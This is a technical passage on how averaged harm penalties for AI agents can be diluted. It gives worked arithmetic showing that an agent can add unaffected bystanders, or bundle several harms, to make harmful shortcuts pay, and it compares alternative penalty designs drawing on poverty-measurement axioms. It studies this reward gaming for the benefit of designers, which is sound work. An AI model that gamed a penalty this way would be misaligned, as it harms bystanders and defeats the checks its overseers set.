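When the shortcut is worth 15, the acting agent takes it with or without newcomers, and adding them only lowers the penalty for the harm. When the shortcut is worth 5, as in the original example, the agent takes the ordinary route if there are no newcomers. If it can add unaffected agents at 0.01 each, it does best to add ninety of them and take the harmful shortcut, which leaves it 3.1 better off than the ordinary route would. This result, the best group size and the rules that follow all come from arithmetic.

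### The price of harm after dilution

The agent's burden is its penalty plus the reward it gives up by adding newcomers. At the best group size, √(λ*H*/*c*), the penalty is √(λ*Hc*). The whole group would cost the same amount again if the agent had to supply every member, but the *n* original bystanders are already there. The burden is therefore

$$2\sqrt{\lambda Hc}-cn .$$

With λ = 1, *H* = 100, *c* = 0.01 and *n* = 10, the formula gives 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. It applies when the best group size is larger than *n*. Otherwise the agent adds nobody and incurs the full penalty, λ*H*/*n*.

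The full penalty is proportional to the total loss, but the burden on the agent grows roughly with the square root of that loss, so quadrupling the loss only about doubles the burden.

| Total loss of the ten bystanders | Full penalty | Newcomers added | Burden | Burden as a share of the full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 22 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 19% |
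| 600 | 60 | 235 | 4.8 | 8% |

The deterrent keeps its full strength for trivial harms and is weakest for the worst ones. In the last row, each of the ten bystanders starts with a value of 60 and loses all of it, and an agent would cause this loss for a gain of 5.

Once the group is large, further harm also adds little to the penalty. With a hundred bystanders in the average, each extra unit of loss adds 0.01 instead of 0.1. A second shortcut that took 50 from each of two other bystanders would add only 1, even if the agent added no one else to the group.

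Because the same newcomers dilute every harm, an agent can gain from causing several harms together even when it would lose from causing any one of them alone. Suppose each newcomer the agent adds deducts 0.2 from its reward, and there are five shortcuts, each worth 5 to the agent and each taking 50 from a different pair of bystanders. For one shortcut, the diluted penalty and the newcomers together deduct 6.9, so the agent refuses it. Two shortcuts bring in 10 but the deduction is 10.6, so it refuses those too. Three bring in 15, and the deduction is only 13.5. The agent does best by taking all five, which bring in 25 for a deduction of 18 and leave each of the ten bystanders 50 worse off. Without dilution, the penalty for all five would have been 50. An evaluator who offered the shortcuts one at a time would see the agent refuse each of them.

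### Raising the penalty weight

The obvious remedy is a larger λ. If *g* is what the agent gains from the harmful action, the burden exceeds the gain when

$$\lambda>\frac{(g+cn)^2}{4cH}.$$

If adding each newcomer reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, the penalty weight λ must be above 5.1²/4, or about 6.5, to deter the agent from taking the shortcut worth 5. If the agent couldn't add anyone, any λ above 0.5 would be enough. The weight needed rises about tenfold each time the reduction per newcomer falls by a factor of ten.

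| Cost per newcomer | λ needed to deter the shortcut | Newcomers the agent would add at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot add any | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 245 |
| 0.001 | 63 | about 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | 625 | about 25,000 |

If the agent loses nothing by adding newcomers and can add any number of them, no λ is high enough to deter the harm. If it can add at most *m*, λ has to exceed *g*(*n* + *m*)/*H*. That threshold is 15.5 for an agent that can add 300 sub-agents this way, and about 1,500 for one that can add 30,000.

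The designer also has to guess the most an agent could gain from a harmful action. Doubling that gain doubles the λ needed to deter the action when there is no dilution, but nearly quadruples it when there is, because the gain enters the formula squared. With dilution, deterring a shortcut worth 10 takes a λ of about 25.5.

A designer who knew both *g* and *c* could still set λ just high enough to deter the shortcut, say at 6.6. But if adding newcomers later became half as burdensome, the burden of the shortcut would fall from about 5.04 to 3.6, and the agent would start taking it again.

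A high λ also causes problems when the agent can't dilute the harm. Suppose a useful job is worth 3 and its noise harms each of the ten bystanders by 0.5. With λ = 0.6, the penalty is 0.3 and the agent does the job. With λ = 6.6, the penalty is 3.3, so the agent refuses if the gate is locked. If the gate is unlocked, it lets in 47 newcomers, which lowers the burden to about 1.05, and does the job. A λ high enough to deter serious harm by an agent that can let in newcomers therefore stops an agent that can't from doing ordinary work. It also gives the agent that can let them in a reason to open the gate before every noisy job.

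### When the group grows by itself

The deterrent can fail even when nobody adds newcomers on purpose. After ninety people move into the block next door, an agent that refused the shortcut last week takes it this week. It gains 4, more than an agent that adds newcomers deliberately, because it gave up nothing to bring them in. Only a λ above 5 would deter it.

In a larger group, a total loss of 200 is still penalized twice as heavily as a total loss of 100, but both penalties are smaller relative to the task reward. Suppose the agent can choose between the ordinary route, the shortcut worth 5 with its total loss of 100, and a second shortcut worth 8 with a total loss of 200. With λ = 1 and up to 20 bystanders, it has no reason to leave the ordinary route. With 21 to 33, it takes the milder shortcut. With 34 or more, it takes the more harmful one, even though its penalty is still the highest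 of the three.

Dilution makes precautions less worthwhile in the same way. Suppose a shortcut is worth 15 to an agent, which can give up 3 of that to go more carefully, so that only one bystander loses 50 instead of two. With ten bystanders, the careful version is better for the agent, by 7 to 5. With a hundred, the careless version is better, by 14 to 11.5. The agent takes the shortcut in both cases, but in the larger group it no longer protects the second person.

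Tarsney and Thomas's theorem about large background populations doesn't help here because it concerns only how an average ranks outcomes. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist then at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, came closer to the difficulty in a paper on a different problem, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He considered designers who respond to Arrhenius's impossibility results by trading total wellbeing against average wellbeing at a fixed rate, and objected that such a rate makes no conceptual sense. A rate that seems right for today's population could fail if technology allowed a much larger population, because average wellbeing might quickly stop having any meaningful influence on the outcome.

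The penalty weight λ is a fixed rate of this kind. The task reward isn't a sum over people, but like a sum, it isn't divided by the size of the group. In Eckersley's case, the total grows with the group while the average stays the same. With the penalty, adding unaffected bystanders shrinks the average but doesn't change the reward. In both cases the balance between the two quantities shifts with group size, so a rate chosen for a group of ten is wrong for a group of a hundred.

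In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, the philosophers Greaves and Ord describe the same imbalance between moral theories. They consider a person who is unsure which view of population ethics is right and chooses by expected moral value, weighting each view's verdict by how likely the view is to be true. In one example, population A has four people at welfare level 50 and population B has sixteen at 25. B has the higher total, 400 against 200, and A has the higher average. Someone who gives the total and average views a probability of one half each and takes the numbers at face value prefers B by 87.5. But if the average view's values are written in units a million times smaller, A comes out far ahead. The theories don't obviously settle which scale to use.

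A designer sets the scale by choosing λ, but a further problem remains, which corresponds to Greaves and Ord's main result. As the number of lives at stake grows, the total view (or a critical-level view) comes to decide certain choices even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to be true, because the amounts at stake on that view keep growing. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject expected moral value. For a penalty, the corresponding result is that the task reward outweighs the penalty because more bystanders are present, which is plainly a defect, since nobody intended it.

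Eckersley proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should have objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain. An agent facing such a comparison might do nothing or ask for human supervision, though he grants that none of the options is ideal. This could help against dilution if the designer made the agent treat a change in the number of bystanders as a source of uncertainty. An agent certain of both λ and the number of bystanders would have no reason to ask for supervision.

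Testing before deployment could catch incidental dilution, but only if the testers thought to vary the number of bystanders. Alamdari and colleagues suggest evaluating a trained policy in simulation while varying the environment, much as programmers test code. If the testers moved the furniture and changed the bystanders' goals but always used ten bystanders, the agent would pass and then take the shortcut in a building with a hundred.

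### One key for two agents

A 2021 experiment by Alamdari and colleagues shows how sharply an agent's behaviour can depend on the weight it gives to others. It takes place in Craft-World, a gridworld loosely based on Minecraft. Two agents enter by the same door, and each has to make a box before leaving. Making a box requires wood, a hammer and the key to the factory, but there is only one key. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1.

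The second agent follows a fixed rule. It picks up the key, the hammer and the wood, in that order of priority, makes its box, and leaves the key at a storage point near the exit. If the key is missing, it collects the hammer and the wood and waits at the storage point. The acting agent learns a policy, and its reward at each step includes the second agent's reward multiplied by a caring coefficient, α₂. The table gives the total rewards after training.

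| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Second agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Alamdari and colleagues calculated the two switching points by hand. At a coefficient of 0.5, the choice between keeping the key and returning it is clear, because the 90 that the second agent saves counts as 45, against a loss of 1.

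The experiment always had exactly two agents, and the second had its own coefficient, so the penalty could not be diluted. Suppose instead that the designer multiplied the coefficient by the average loss of all *N* agents present, and that only the second agent had any use for the key. The acting agent's penalty for keeping the key would then be 0.5 × 90/*N*, which exceeds 1 only if *N* is below 45. With 45 or more agents, the acting agent has no reason to return the key, so the second agent doesn't get it.

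If the acting agent could add unaffected agents itself, with the second agent as the only bystander at first, and each newcomer added *c* to its burden, its lowest total burden for keeping the key would be 2√(45*c*) − *c*. This is less than the burden of 1 for returning the key only if *c* is below about 0.0056. At that value, it would add just under ninety agents. If *c* were 0.001, it would add 211 and bear a total burden of about 0.42, which is 0.58 less than if it returned the key, while the other agent would lose 90.

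In the current Craft-World, the acting agent couldn't gain by adding unaffected agents to dilute the harm. Any extra step lowers its reward by 1, as much as returning the key does, so even a gate that admitted a thousand agents in one step wouldn't be worth opening. Dilution would have to come from agents who arrived on their own, or from an action the acting agent was going to take anyway.

The experiment also shows the trouble with a higher coefficient. With a thousand agents in the average, the acting agent returns the key only if the coefficient is above 11.1. If an agent with that coefficient later met the second agent alone, it would stand aside and let the other go first, leaving itself 8 worse off and the other 8 better off, with no overall gain. In a version where the second agent starts after the acting agent has left, the acting agent can also carry extra materials to the factory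 for the second agent. Alamdari and colleagues found in 2022 that at high coefficients it did this even though it greatly reduced its own reward, and the average reward of the two fell.

### What experiments exist

No experiment appears to have measured how an agent's behaviour changes as unaffected agents are added to an average. The closest evidence is a mail-room test in a 2022 conference paper by Alamdari and colleagues. The acting agent uses the only key to collect a package, then leaves the key in one of three places. Five other agents might need it next, and they can't all enter every room. The acting agent's extra reward is α₂ times the share of the five who could reach the key.

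With α₂ = 1, the acting agent left the key in the closest room, where two of the five agents could get it. With α₂ = 5, it walked further, to a room open to four of them, and with α₂ = 25 it walked to the common area, where all five had access. Alamdari and colleagues describe α₂ as a "budget" that sets how much the acting agent will give up so that another can act. Under an equal-weight average, this budget is divided equally among the agents, so α₂ = 25 allows 5 steps for each of the five.

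If the average covered 45 more agents who could reach the key in any of the three places, the same budget would come to half a step per agent. The acting agent would then no longer go to the common area for the fifth agent. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, because the experiment varied the weight and kept the group fixed. The original average also reflected the acting agent's uncertainty about which of the five would come.

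*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), a follow-up on side effects that change what people know or believe, used a single robot and a single human. The robot cooked with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. The human would later want one or the other and would look first in its original place, and the robot treated the two possibilities as equally likely. With a coefficient of 4.01 on its extra reward, the robot put everything back where it had found it, which reduced its own reward by 4. A robot without the extra reward left everything in one cupboard, and a human looking for the dishes lost 7.

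The coefficient leaves less room for dilution than it seems to. If the robot averaged over eight people and only one of them wanted the dishes, that person's loss would count for 4.01 × 7/8, or about 3.5, and putting both things back would no longer be worth 4. The experiment never included more than one human, so this effect couldn't have appeared.

Later work on considerate agents has not filled the gap. Alamdari and colleagues restated the approach in 2024 for AI systems that act with little supervision, but they kept the probability-weighted average and reported no new experiment. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, trained an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid containing large water vats, which it can smash. One of the vats may have a person trapped inside. Their side-effect penalty uses value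 functions that the agent learns from random rewards, so it doesn't depend on how many people are present, and that number stayed fixed in each environment.

Their results do bear on how behaviour changes when a term in the reward gains or loses influence. In a simple layout where the vat holding the person stood in the agent's way, an agent with only the task reward smashed it, freeing the person, in 98.7% of episodes. Adding the side-effect penalty cut rescues to 0.3%, and then adding a term for the trapped person's situation raised them to 99.8%. Switching a whole term on or off is cruder than diluting it, but the behaviour went from one extreme to the other, as it does at the thresholds in Craft-World. The agent's choice may therefore change with little warning as a penalty is diluted.

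The closest thing to a published safeguard is theoretical. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective for an AI system to protect the power of a whole population, where a person's power is roughly the number of goals they could attain. One of their axioms requires that adding an "all powerful" person leave the population's score unchanged. They say they want to avoid giving the most powerful people too much weight, and they don't discuss penalties that an agent might dilute. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

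## Why size-independence and resistance to dilution conflict

Economists had earlier proposed axioms similar to Heitzig and Potham's for how a measure of poverty should change when people join a population. Most poverty indexes combine people's shortfalls below the poverty line and, like the poverty gap index, divide by the size of the population, so adding people who are not poor can lower the index, just as adding unaffected agents can lower an average loss.

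Hassoun's axiom allows measured poverty to rise, but not fall, when someone who isn't poor joins the population. Kundu and Smith had proposed an opposing axiom in 1983, under which every non-poor arrival lowers measured poverty. In one of Hassoun's examples, four people are all below the poverty line, some further than others. Sen's index, which combines the share of people who are poor with the depth and inequality of their poverty, is 0.4464. When six people above the line join, the index drops to 0.1786, four-tenths of its old value. Adding *m* unaffected agents to a group of *n* shrinks an average loss by the same factor, *n*/(*n* + *m*).

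Hassoun traces the fault to the division and recommends leaving it out. Her preferred index expresses each shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, raises it to a power above 1 so that deeper poverty counts for more, and adds up the results. In her earlier example of six people, the index with squared shortfalls rises from 1.125 to 1.1875 when a third person falls below the line. It rises by the same amount whether or not the two newcomers join.

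She means her index to describe poverty, not to guide action. But she points out that anyone who used the standard indexes as guides would spend resources bringing rich people into a population instead of helping the poor people already there. An acting agent that opens a gate to lower its average-loss penalty does the equivalent.

### Three demands that no penalty can meet

Economists divide by population size so that they can compare populations of different sizes. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, lists "population invariance" among six basic properties of a poverty measure. Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2002), in *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement*, explain the idea with two identical societies that merge. The merged society has twice as many poor people as each original society, but the same poverty index.

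*An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons* (Hassoun and Subramanian, 2012) shows that size-independence, which it calls replication invariance, is incompatible with other plausible axioms. *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* (Subramanian, 2012) gives several short proofs, one of which applies to harm penalties if losses replace shortfalls.

Suppose a penalty *P* depends only on the list of bystanders' losses, in any order. A designer might want it to meet three demands:

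- Size-independence: copying every bystander, along with its loss, leaves the penalty unchanged.
- Dilution resistance: adding unaffected agents leaves the penalty unchanged.
- Sensitivity to numbers: in a group of a given size, harming more members equally badly makes the penalty larger.

Take one bystander who loses 50 and one who loses nothing, and copy both. Size-independence requires the same penalty for the four as for the two. Now remove the two unaffected agents from the group of four, which by dilution resistance makes no difference either:

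$$P(50,0)=P(50,50,0,0)=P(50,50).$$

But sensitivity to numbers requires *P*(50, 50) to be larger than *P*(50, 0), because harming both agents in a group of two is worse than harming one. So no penalty can meet all three demands. Removing the unaffected agent from (50, 0) also gives *P*(50) = *P*(50, 50), so size-independence and resistance to dilution together require the same penalty for one harmed agent as for two equally harmed agents.

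The same three lists show where particular penalties fail.

| Penalty | One loses 50, one unaffected | Both copied | Unaffected agents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total loss | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Average loss among those harmed | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average harm over all bystanders changes when the unaffected agents leave, so it isn't resistant to dilution. The total harm changes when the group doubles, so it isn't independent of size. The average among only those harmed stays the same in both cases, but this means it doesn't reflect the second victim added when the group doubles.

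Sensitivity to numbers has to be limited to comparisons between groups of the same size. Otherwise it would conflict with size-independence. When one harmed agent is copied to make two, the penalty would have to rise to meet the first condition and stay the same to meet the second. The average loss meets the limited version of sensitivity to numbers but not the broader one. If all ten bystanders lose 50, the average is 50, and it stays at 50 when an eleventh arrives and also loses 50. Hassoun reports the same complaint about the share of people who are poor, which can't rise when more poor people join a population where everyone is already poor.

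### Weaker demands conflict too

A designer might relax dilution resistance and let the penalty rise when unaffected agents arrive, as long as it never falls. That isn't enough to escape the contradiction. Adding two unaffected agents to the harmed pair now gives

$$P(50,50)\le P(50,50,0,0)=P(50,0),$$

which still contradicts sensitivity to numbers. Subramanian proves a similar result for poverty indexes, using Hassoun's axiom in the form that forbids poverty to fall when a non-poor person joins.

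Another of his proofs doesn't use copying. It applies to indexes with a fixed maximum, which they reach when everyone has zero income. Designers might want a maximum penalty too, like the maximum in the SafeLife score. Suppose a bystander can lose at most 60, so a single bystander who loses 60 incurs the maximum penalty. If an unaffected agent joins, the penalty must not fall, so it stays at the maximum. If another bystander then joins and also loses 60, the penalty should rise because the harmed now outnumber the unaffected, but it can't go above the maximum.

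Accepting dilution as an axiom also causes problems. As Chakravarty and colleagues recount, Kundu and Smith proved that no poverty index can rise with every additional poor person, fall with every additional non-poor person and also satisfy Sen's principle that poverty increases whenever a poor person loses income to someone richer.

All these results assume that the index or penalty depends only on the list of incomes or losses and the size of the group. They don't cover a penalty that also uses other facts, such as who was present before the acting agent did anything.

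### Giving up sensitivity to numbers

A penalty that is both size-independent and resistant to dilution can depend only on what proportion of the harmed bystanders suffer each size of loss. It must therefore be the same for taking 50 from two bystanders out of ten as for taking 50 from all ten. Removing the eight unaffected bystanders doesn't change the penalty, and neither does replacing the remaining pair with five copies of it, which gives ten people who each lose 50. An agent that had already taken 50 from two bystanders would face no further penalty for taking 50 from each of the other eight.

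The income-gap ratio, used to measure poverty, is an index of this kind. It is the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the poverty line. Subramanian imagines two populations of a million people each, with a poverty line of 100. In the first, one person has no income and everyone else is at the line. In the second, everyone has an income of 0.01. The ratio is 1 for the first population and 0.9999 for the second, so the first counts as poorer even though everyone in the second is almost destitute.

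A penalty that averages only over harmed bystanders could also reward the agent for harming someone. If one bystander loses 50 and another loses 10, the average loss is 30. If the agent spares the second bystander, the average rises to 50, so with λ = 1 the penalty increases by 20 even though the agent does less harm.

Basing the penalty on the largest loss avoids that incentive but ignores every loss except the worst. Subramanian describes the corresponding poverty index, which gives the same value whether one person is at zero and the rest are at 99 or everyone is at zero. Sensitivity to numbers therefore looks like the most damaging of the three requirements to give up, at least for a designer who wants the agent to stop harming people after the first victim.

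### Giving up dilution resistance

The average-loss penalty gives up dilution resistance. Subramanian objects to the corresponding poverty indexes for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone exploiting them. Most indexes ignore income gains among people already above the poverty line, on the grounds that poverty concerns only the poor. He argues that, by the same reasoning, the number of non-poor people shouldn't matter either. He thinks an index can consistently take account of both their incomes and their number, or of neither, but not of only one.

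The average-loss penalty ignores gains to bystanders, so the agent can't cancel a harm to some people by benefiting others. But because the penalty averages over all bystanders, the agent can still shrink it by adding people it doesn't affect.

Consistency alone isn't enough, though. An average-value penalty is consistent in Subramanian's sense because it responds to both bystanders' gains and their number, but it is even easier to erase. The combination he criticises, counting bystanders while ignoring their gains, can also be reasonable. A murder rate depends on how many survivors there are but not on how well they live, and it is a sensible measure of how dangerous a city is.

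### Rates and counts

The best reason for keeping size-independence is that the average loss is also the expected loss of a bystander picked at random. In a group of *n*, each bystander has a 1/*n* chance of being picked, so the two are equal. Copying the whole group leaves this expected loss unchanged.

Chakravarty and colleagues call this view of poverty the economist's instinct. They contrast it with the view of people who run soup kitchens and homeless shelters, who think poverty has risen when they have more people to feed. In Ghana, the share of people in poverty fell by about one percentage point a year between 1987 and 1991, but the population grew by around two per cent a year, and the number of poor people rose. The World Bank and the IMF presented the falling share as a success for the policies they had recommended, while their critics in civil society saw more poor people in the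 streets.

Both sides had their numbers right. In *Counting the poor*, Subramanian (2002) warned that leaving unclear whether "the extent of poverty" is adjusted for population size leads to consistency problems. His later overview distinguishes how poor a society is from how much poverty it contains. Hassoun suggests that Swaziland might be poorer than China because a larger share of its people are poor, but contain less poverty because it has fewer poor people.

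A harm penalty is supposed to penalize the acting agent for the damage it does, so it should depend on how much harm there is. One of Hassoun's examples supports using a count to measure amounts of this kind. If a population made up entirely of poor people doubles, its poverty rate stays at 100%, but she thinks everyone can agree that there is more poverty than before. This counts directly against size-independence, because the only change is that the population has been copied.

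### When the agent's gain grows too

Even where a rate seems appropriate, size-independence can have an unwelcome result if the acting agent's gain grows with the group. Suppose a building has three floors with ten bystanders each, and every floor has a shortcut worth 5 that takes 50 from each of two bystanders. With λ = 1, three agents working on one floor each would all refuse, because each would gain 5 and incur a penalty of 10. A single agent responsible for the whole building could take all three shortcuts and gain 15. The total loss would be 300, but the average over thirty bystanders would still be 10, leaving the agent with a net gain of 5.

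The same six people are harmed as if the three separate agents had all taken their shortcuts, and no bystanders have been added. The designer has only changed which bystanders are averaged together. Copying the floor duplicates both the task reward and the harm, but a size-independent penalty does not change.

Penalizing the agent 0.1 for each unit of total loss would prevent this. The penalty would be 10 against a gain of 5 on one floor, and 30 against a gain of 15 on three. The case for using the same λ on an average in buildings of every size therefore depends on the agent's gain staying about the same as the number of bystanders grows. That may be true of a robot that fetches one package, but it is less likely for a system that does a separate job for every resident.

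### Giving up size-independence

When the gain does stay the same, a penalty without size-independence outweighs any fixed task reward in a large enough building, because slight disturbances to each person add up. Designers adopted averaging to avoid this problem.

Hassoun mentions a related objection to her own index, which is that a sum of shortfalls is impractical because it can range from zero to infinity. She isn't sure why this should matter in a world with finitely many people. It may not matter when comparing the poverty of two populations, but the acting agent has to weigh the sum against its task reward.

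Another objection to Hassoun's index is that it falls if poor people die. She replies that this is no reason to kill them, and that using any metric for policy takes "at least a modicum of good judgement". An agent that only maximises its reward can't supply that judgement, so her reply is of little use to its designer. But the objection doesn't favor averaging, because an average of losses also falls when the victims are no longer counted.

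Chakravarty and colleagues propose a compromise. Their family of indexes adds up a measure of each person's deprivation and subtracts a correction that grows with the population:

$$T-\alpha\,w(n).$$

*T* is the sum, *w* is an increasing function such as log(1 + *n*), and α sets how much population growth counts. If α is zero, the index depends only on the poor. If α is large, the index can fall when the number of poor people grows more slowly than the population. They recommend this family of indices for empirical and policy work that should give some weight to both the economist's view and the practitioner's.

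Used as a harm penalty, this compromise would be neither size-independent nor resistant to dilution when α is positive. With *w* = log(1 + *n*) (natural logarithm), adding ninety unaffected agents to ten bystanders lowers the penalty by about 2.2α. The reduction is the same whether the acting agent has harmed two people or nobody, so the agent would have a reason to enlarge the group even when it took the ordinary route.

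Subramanian suggests that empirical work on the prevalence of poverty may do best to report both the share and the number of people who are poor. An agent needs a single reward to maximise, so its designer can't simply give it both kinds of measure. But the designer can train the agent on a penalty that resists dilution and use the average loss to compare test results from buildings of different sizes. The agent could still lower the average during a test, but the score gives it no incentive to do so if it isn't trained on the score and can't use it to plan.

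## Alternatives to averaging and what each gives up

A designer could train the agent on the sum of losses, the largest loss, the average among harmed bystanders, the median, or an average whose divisor stays fixed when newcomers arrive. The table applies these measures to the shortcut, which takes 50 from each of two bystanders. Results below that are not credited to a named author are arithmetic, not published findings.

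| Measure | Ten bystanders | With 90 unaffected newcomers | With 90 newcomers who lose 9 each | Ten bystanders, the other eight losing 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 10.8 |
| Sum of losses | 100 | 100 | 910 | 108 |
| Largest single loss | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average over harmed bystanders | 50 | 50 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Median loss | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Original bystanders' losses, divided by 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
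| Everyone's losses, divided by 10 | 10 | 10 | 91 | 10.8 |
| Sum divided by the square root of *n* | 31.6 | 10 | 91 | 34.2 |

The measures are on different scales, so each needs its own penalty weight. With ten bystanders, a weight of 0.1 on the sum or 0.2 on the largest loss gives the shortcut a penalty of 10, the same as the average-loss penalty with λ = 1.

### The sum of losses

If the penalty sums harm over bystanders, unaffected newcomers add nothing to it and harmed newcomers raise it, so the acting agent can't dilute it by adding people. But a weight that suits one building may not suit another. For example, the noisy job is worth 3 to the agent and takes 0.5 from every bystander. With a weight of 0.1 on the sum, each person within earshot adds 0.05 to the penalty, so the agent does the job when ten people are present and refuses it when there are more than sixty.

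For a building of a hundred people, the designer could lower the weight to 0.01. The agent would then do the noisy job, but the penalty for the shortcut would be only 1, so it would take the shortcut too. Resetting the weight in inverse proportion to the size of each building gives the same penalties at the start of the task as averaging the losses. The sum and the average then differ only if the group changes afterwards.

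Part of the difficulty is that many tiny losses count as much as a few large ones. Hassoun's poverty index raises each shortfall to a power above 1, and a designer could do the same with losses. The squared losses from the shortcut add up to 5,000, so a weight of 0.002 gives a penalty of 10. The noise then adds only 0.0005 per person, so the agent keeps doing the job until there are more than 6,000 people. But the penalty is weak against widespread small harms. Taking 1 from each of 5,000 people incurs the same penalty as the shortcut, although the total loss is fifty times as large.

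A sum also gives the agent a reason to keep out people it might harm. Suppose ten visitors are waiting at the gate during the noisy job, and each would lose 0.5 if let in. At the original weight of 0.1, letting them in would add 0.5 to the penalty, so the agent keeps the gate shut if that lowers its reward by less than 0.5. An average-loss penalty gives it no such reason, because adding visitors who lose 0.5 each doesn't change an average that is already 0.5.

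Keeping people away is sometimes right, as when a robot clears a room before moving a piano. But if the penalty leaves out people outside the gate, the agent has no reason to consider what they lose by being kept there. If the penalty includes them, and each loses 5 by being shut out, excluding them adds 5 to the penalty, so the agent lets them in.

### The largest loss and the worst-off bystander

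A penalty on the largest loss in a group resists dilution, because adding people can never reduce that loss. But it doesn't count smaller losses. If the largest loss is 50, the penalty stays at 50 even when ninety newcomers lose 9 each.

The minimum-based rewards that Alamdari and colleagues proposed in 2021 depend on how badly off someone is, not on how much they have lost. One of them uses the lowest value among all the value functions that the agent considers possible, however improbable. In the room with the doll, this reward led the acting agent to put the doll where the longest walk for any other agent would be as short as possible. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that this reward may help to avoid rare disasters.

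A single miserable bystander can prevent a reward based on the minimum value from penalizing harm to others. The shortcut lowers the minimum among the original ten bystanders from 60 to 10. If an eleventh were already at 0, the minimum would be 0 with or without the shortcut. The acting agent would gain nothing by bringing in such a person, since that would lower the minimum by 60, compared with 50 for the shortcut, but someone at 0 might already live in the building.

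The version that looks for the worst-off agent can also drop an agent from consideration because it cares more about that agent. This is because it multiplies each agent's value by that agent's caring coefficient before taking the minimum. If one bystander is at 10 and another at 15, doubling the first one's coefficient raises the 10 to 20, and the second bystander then determines the reward. This doesn't happen when values are negative, as they generally are in gridworlds where every step gives a reward of −1.

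### Harmed bystanders only, and the median

Averaging over only the harmed bystanders keeps the penalty at 50 when unaffected newcomers arrive, but it lets the agent lower the penalty by slightly harming more bystanders. If the shortcut is worth 15 and λ is 1, the agent refuses it at a penalty of 50. If the agent also takes 1 from each of the other eight bystanders, the penalty falls to 10.8 and the shortcut becomes worth taking.

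If the penalty averages only over those harmed, newcomers can still dilute it, provided that the AI harms them too. Suppose two of ten bystanders lose 100 in total, an average of 50. If ninety newcomers lose 0.01 each, the average among those harmed falls to 100.9/92, or about 1.1. Ignoring losses below a threshold doesn't solve this, because the AI can cause losses just above it. With a threshold of 5, taking 5.1 from each of the other eight bystanders would lower the average from 50 to about 14.1.

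The median, the middle value when losses are in order of size, is zero in the original example because only two of the ten bystanders lose anything. It stays at zero whenever fewer than half the group is harmed, however large the losses. Statisticians often use medians because a few extreme values hardly affect them, but here the extreme values are the victims' losses.

Even when most bystanders lose something, a few newcomers can bring the median to zero. Suppose six of the ten lose 50 each:

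| Unaffected newcomers | Bystanders who lose 0 | Bystanders who lose 50 | Median loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 50 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 23.1 |

With three newcomers, the penalty disappears although the total loss is still 300. The average-loss penalty falls by less than a quarter.

### Freezing the average

A designer can keep the average and stop newcomers from changing its divisor. Let *n*₀ be the number of bystanders when the agent starts work. One option is to average over only those people:

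$$\frac{\lambda}{n_0}\sum_{i\in\text{originals}}\ell_i$$

A penalty that covers only a list of original bystanders isn't affected by new arrivals, but it doesn't protect them either. The agent would rather take 60 from each of ninety newcomers than take 1 from a single original bystander. A household robot with this penalty could ignore harm to guests, new tenants, and a baby born after it was installed. If the list names individuals, people who leave stay on it, so the agent can't lower the penalty by driving its victims away.

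Another option is to add up everyone's losses, including those of newcomers, and still divide by the original number:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n_0}\sum_{\text{everyone}}\ell_i$$

This fixed-divisor penalty stays at 10 when the ninety newcomers are unaffected and rises to 91 when they lose 9 each. It is a sum whose weight is set by the size of the original group, so it has the drawbacks of a sum if a building fills up after the count. With *n*₀ = 10 and λ = 1, the agent refuses the noisy job once more than sixty people live in the building.

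The result also depends on when the designer counts bystanders. If a robot starts work in an empty house, *n*₀ is zero and the formula is undefined. If the designer counts at the start of each task, the agent can let ninety people in at the end of one task and begin the next with *n*₀ = 100, which lowers the penalty for the shortcut to 1. An agent trained on single tasks has no reason to do this, because the benefit comes in the next task, but one trained on a series of tasks does.

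The designer could instead divide by the number of bystanders who would have been there if the agent had never acted, as SafeLife's score does with green cells. People the agent brings in then don't change the divisor, but people who move in next door for their own reasons still dilute the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step gives less protection, because if the agent opens the gate at one step and takes the shortcut at the next, the ninety are already present in the second comparison.

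### Why a fixed divisor avoids the conflict

The proof that size-independence, dilution resistance and sensitivity to numbers conflict applies only to penalties calculated solely from a list of losses. Such a penalty must have the same value for (50, 50) whether two unaffected agents have left the group or were never in it. The fixed-divisor penalty can differ between these cases because it also depends on *n*₀.

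| Losses | Original number | Penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One loses 50, one unaffected | 2 | 25 |
| The same group copied | 4 | 25 |
| The copied group after its two unaffected members leave | 4 | 25 |
| Two lose 50 each, with nobody else ever present | 2 | 50 |

The last two rows have the same losses but different penalties because the groups started at different sizes. Copying a group doesn't change the penalty if its original size is doubled too. Unaffected agents who arrive or leave later don't change the penalty, but harming more people raises it.

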